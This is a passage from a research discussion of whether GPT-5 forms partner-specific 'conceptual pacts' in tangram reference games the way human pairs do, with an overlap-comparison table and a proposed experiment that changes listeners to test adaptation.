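2. Find a round from another pair about the same tangram, at nearly the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds should also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
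3. Treat the two rounds as a conversation between a player from the first pair and a player from the second. Both have experience of the game, but not with each other.
4. Repeat this for the other rounds, then look for expressions that both players used. Ignore common words and count close variants such as "angular shape" and "angled form" as one expression.
5. Calculate the share of turns that contain at least one shared expression, and compare it with the share in real pairs.

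Suppose one human pair calls a figure "the batman" and another calls it "the dancer". An artificial pair, made by joining one player from each, would have no name in common. If all four players had called it "the triangle on a wide rectangle", the artificial pair's wording would overlap as much as that of the real pairs. Equal overlap in real and artificial pairs therefore suggests that the players' common wording did not depend on their shared history.

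The last column of the table divides the number of different shared expressions by the number of rounds.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Rounds | Turns with a shared expression | Different shared expressions per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, real | 42 | 3,288 | About 20% | 0.15 |
| People, artificial | 21 | 204 | Very few | 0.05 |
| GPT-5, real | 45 | 905 | 97.9% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5, artificial | 20 | 238 | 98.2% | 2.2 |

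For people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, the estimated odds were 1.26 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 coordinated without forming conceptual pacts, and that the overlap came from its general style and vocabulary.

The human result agrees with the typed tangram games that Hawkins and colleagues analysed, in which different pairs' descriptions became less alike over time. For one figure, several pairs settled on "ghost" or "angel", while another pair shortened a description of someone with raised arms to "choir singer".

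### How much the equal overlap shows

The comparison is weaker for GPT-5 than it appears in the table because GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with seven for people. Almost any turn that long would contain something the other player had also said. Overlap was 98% even in artificial pairs, so real pairs had almost no room to score higher. GPT-5 could have used some partner-specific wording that this measure would miss.

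Real GPT-5 pairs shared more expressions per round than artificial ones (last column), so adaptation to a partner may have had a small effect. But the real pairs' games were also longer, which gave them more chances to repeat each other. When Wang and colleagues counted how often players reused shared expressions, they found a modest difference in the middle rounds, and they allow that shared history contributed a little.

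GPT-5 also had few opportunities to form a pact. The program ended a session as soon as a speaker revealed a tag, which happened in all 45 sessions. Each piece that came up was the target only 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The published totals leave 45 failed rounds, one per session, so the failures were probably revealed tags rather than mistaken choices. GPT-5's rising error rate in later rounds is therefore weak evidence that its descriptions got worse.

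The artificial GPT-5 pairs were also copies of the same model, whereas the artificial human pairs were different people. Copies are likely to choose similar words from the start, so they have little to negotiate. The experiment shows that high overlap between copies is not evidence of a pact, but it can't show that GPT-5 would fail to form one with a partner who spoke differently.

### Is a full description a reasonable strategy?

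Arguably, the models don't need pacts. If a speaker can recall everything and longer messages take no extra effort, it is sensible to send a clear message that works without any shared history. Such a message would also work for a new listener or a partner who has forgotten the agreed name. From the beginning, GPT-5's pairs needed only about two turns to find a piece, while people needed almost four during their first 20 rounds.

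The lack of a penalty for length does seem to matter, since two of the speakers that Wright and Suhr trained became wordier under rewards that ignored length. In Wang and colleagues' game, neither the people nor GPT-5 was told to be brief, but the human sessions lasted 15 minutes and players earned a point for each correct guess, so shorter descriptions gave them time to earn more points. GPT-5 had no such time limit, so its long descriptions are weak evidence that it couldn't have shortened them.

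The defence is less convincing when a person has to read the messages. GPT-5 pairs exchanged about 129 words per round, while human pairs exchanged about 21. Vaduguru and colleagues found that people responded faster to their trained speaker's messages by the fourth time an image came up. Responses were 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams.

The defence also does not explain why models change their wording. A speaker with perfect recall could repeat the same full description in every round, yet in January GPT-5.2 kept introducing new words with human listeners. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 2003 experiment by Metzing and Brennan, in which people found a new name for a familiar object harder to understand when it came from the partner who had established the old name than when it came from someone else. Changing a name can therefore make a message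 harder to follow even if the new name is just as accurate.

Whether the models have perfect recall also depends on the set-up, as the January experiment showed. With the implicit prompt, the models did have a stated preference for short turns, although they had no penalty for length to weigh against the value of extra detail. The defence is therefore most plausible for two copies of a model that keep the full history and have no reason to be brief.

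### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could start from the June basket game and keep the output format and earlier pictures the same in every condition. One group of speakers would have no reason to be brief. A second would lose a few points for each word but would not be told to shorten or reuse descriptions. A third would be told to do so but would lose no points. If only the second and third groups became briefer, a lack of incentive would be a good explanation for the first group's long messages.

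That would still not show whether the brevity depended on the partner. A speaker that responds only to the penalty on length could use short labels from the first message, whereas one that adapts should begin with enough detail for a stranger and drop it as the listener shows understanding.

The speaker should therefore play four rounds with one listener, four with a new listener, and then one more with the first. The listeners should be people, or at least models from another company. Each listener should suggest unusual names for some of the baskets, such as "the beehive" from the first and "the turban" from the second. The experimenter must tell the speaker when the listener changes and that the new one hasn't seen the earlier conversation.

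| Change in the game | If the speaker only follows an instruction to be brief | If the speaker keeps to its own habits | If the speaker adapts to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new listener joins | Messages stay short | Length and wording stay the same | Messages lengthen, then shorten again |
| The new listener suggests another name | The speaker may keep either name | The speaker keeps its own wording | The speaker adopts the new name with this listener |
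| The first listener returns | Messages stay short | Length and wording stay the same | The speaker returns to the first listener's name |

A speaker can also be consistent by copying its own earlier messages, and the suggested names can distinguish this from adaptation. If it says "the beehive" to one listener and "the turban" to the other, its wording must depend on the partner. The speaker would be unlikely to choose either name by itself, so the names also avoid the chance overlap that can occur between long messages.

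Researchers could also have the listener repeatedly mistake one basket for another, to see whether the speaker adds detail for that basket alone. The June version of the explicit prompt would spoil this test unless they removed the exception that allowed longer descriptions if the partner kept getting a basket wrong.

The first change of listener is the clearest test of whether a speaker adapts to its partner, because a speaker that stays brief after many changes may have learned what the group knows. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drawing game in which groups of eight people took turns as partners. At first, players treated each new partner as a stranger, but after several changes they began with the drawings that had worked for others in the group. By then, they could reasonably expect a new partner to know those drawings.
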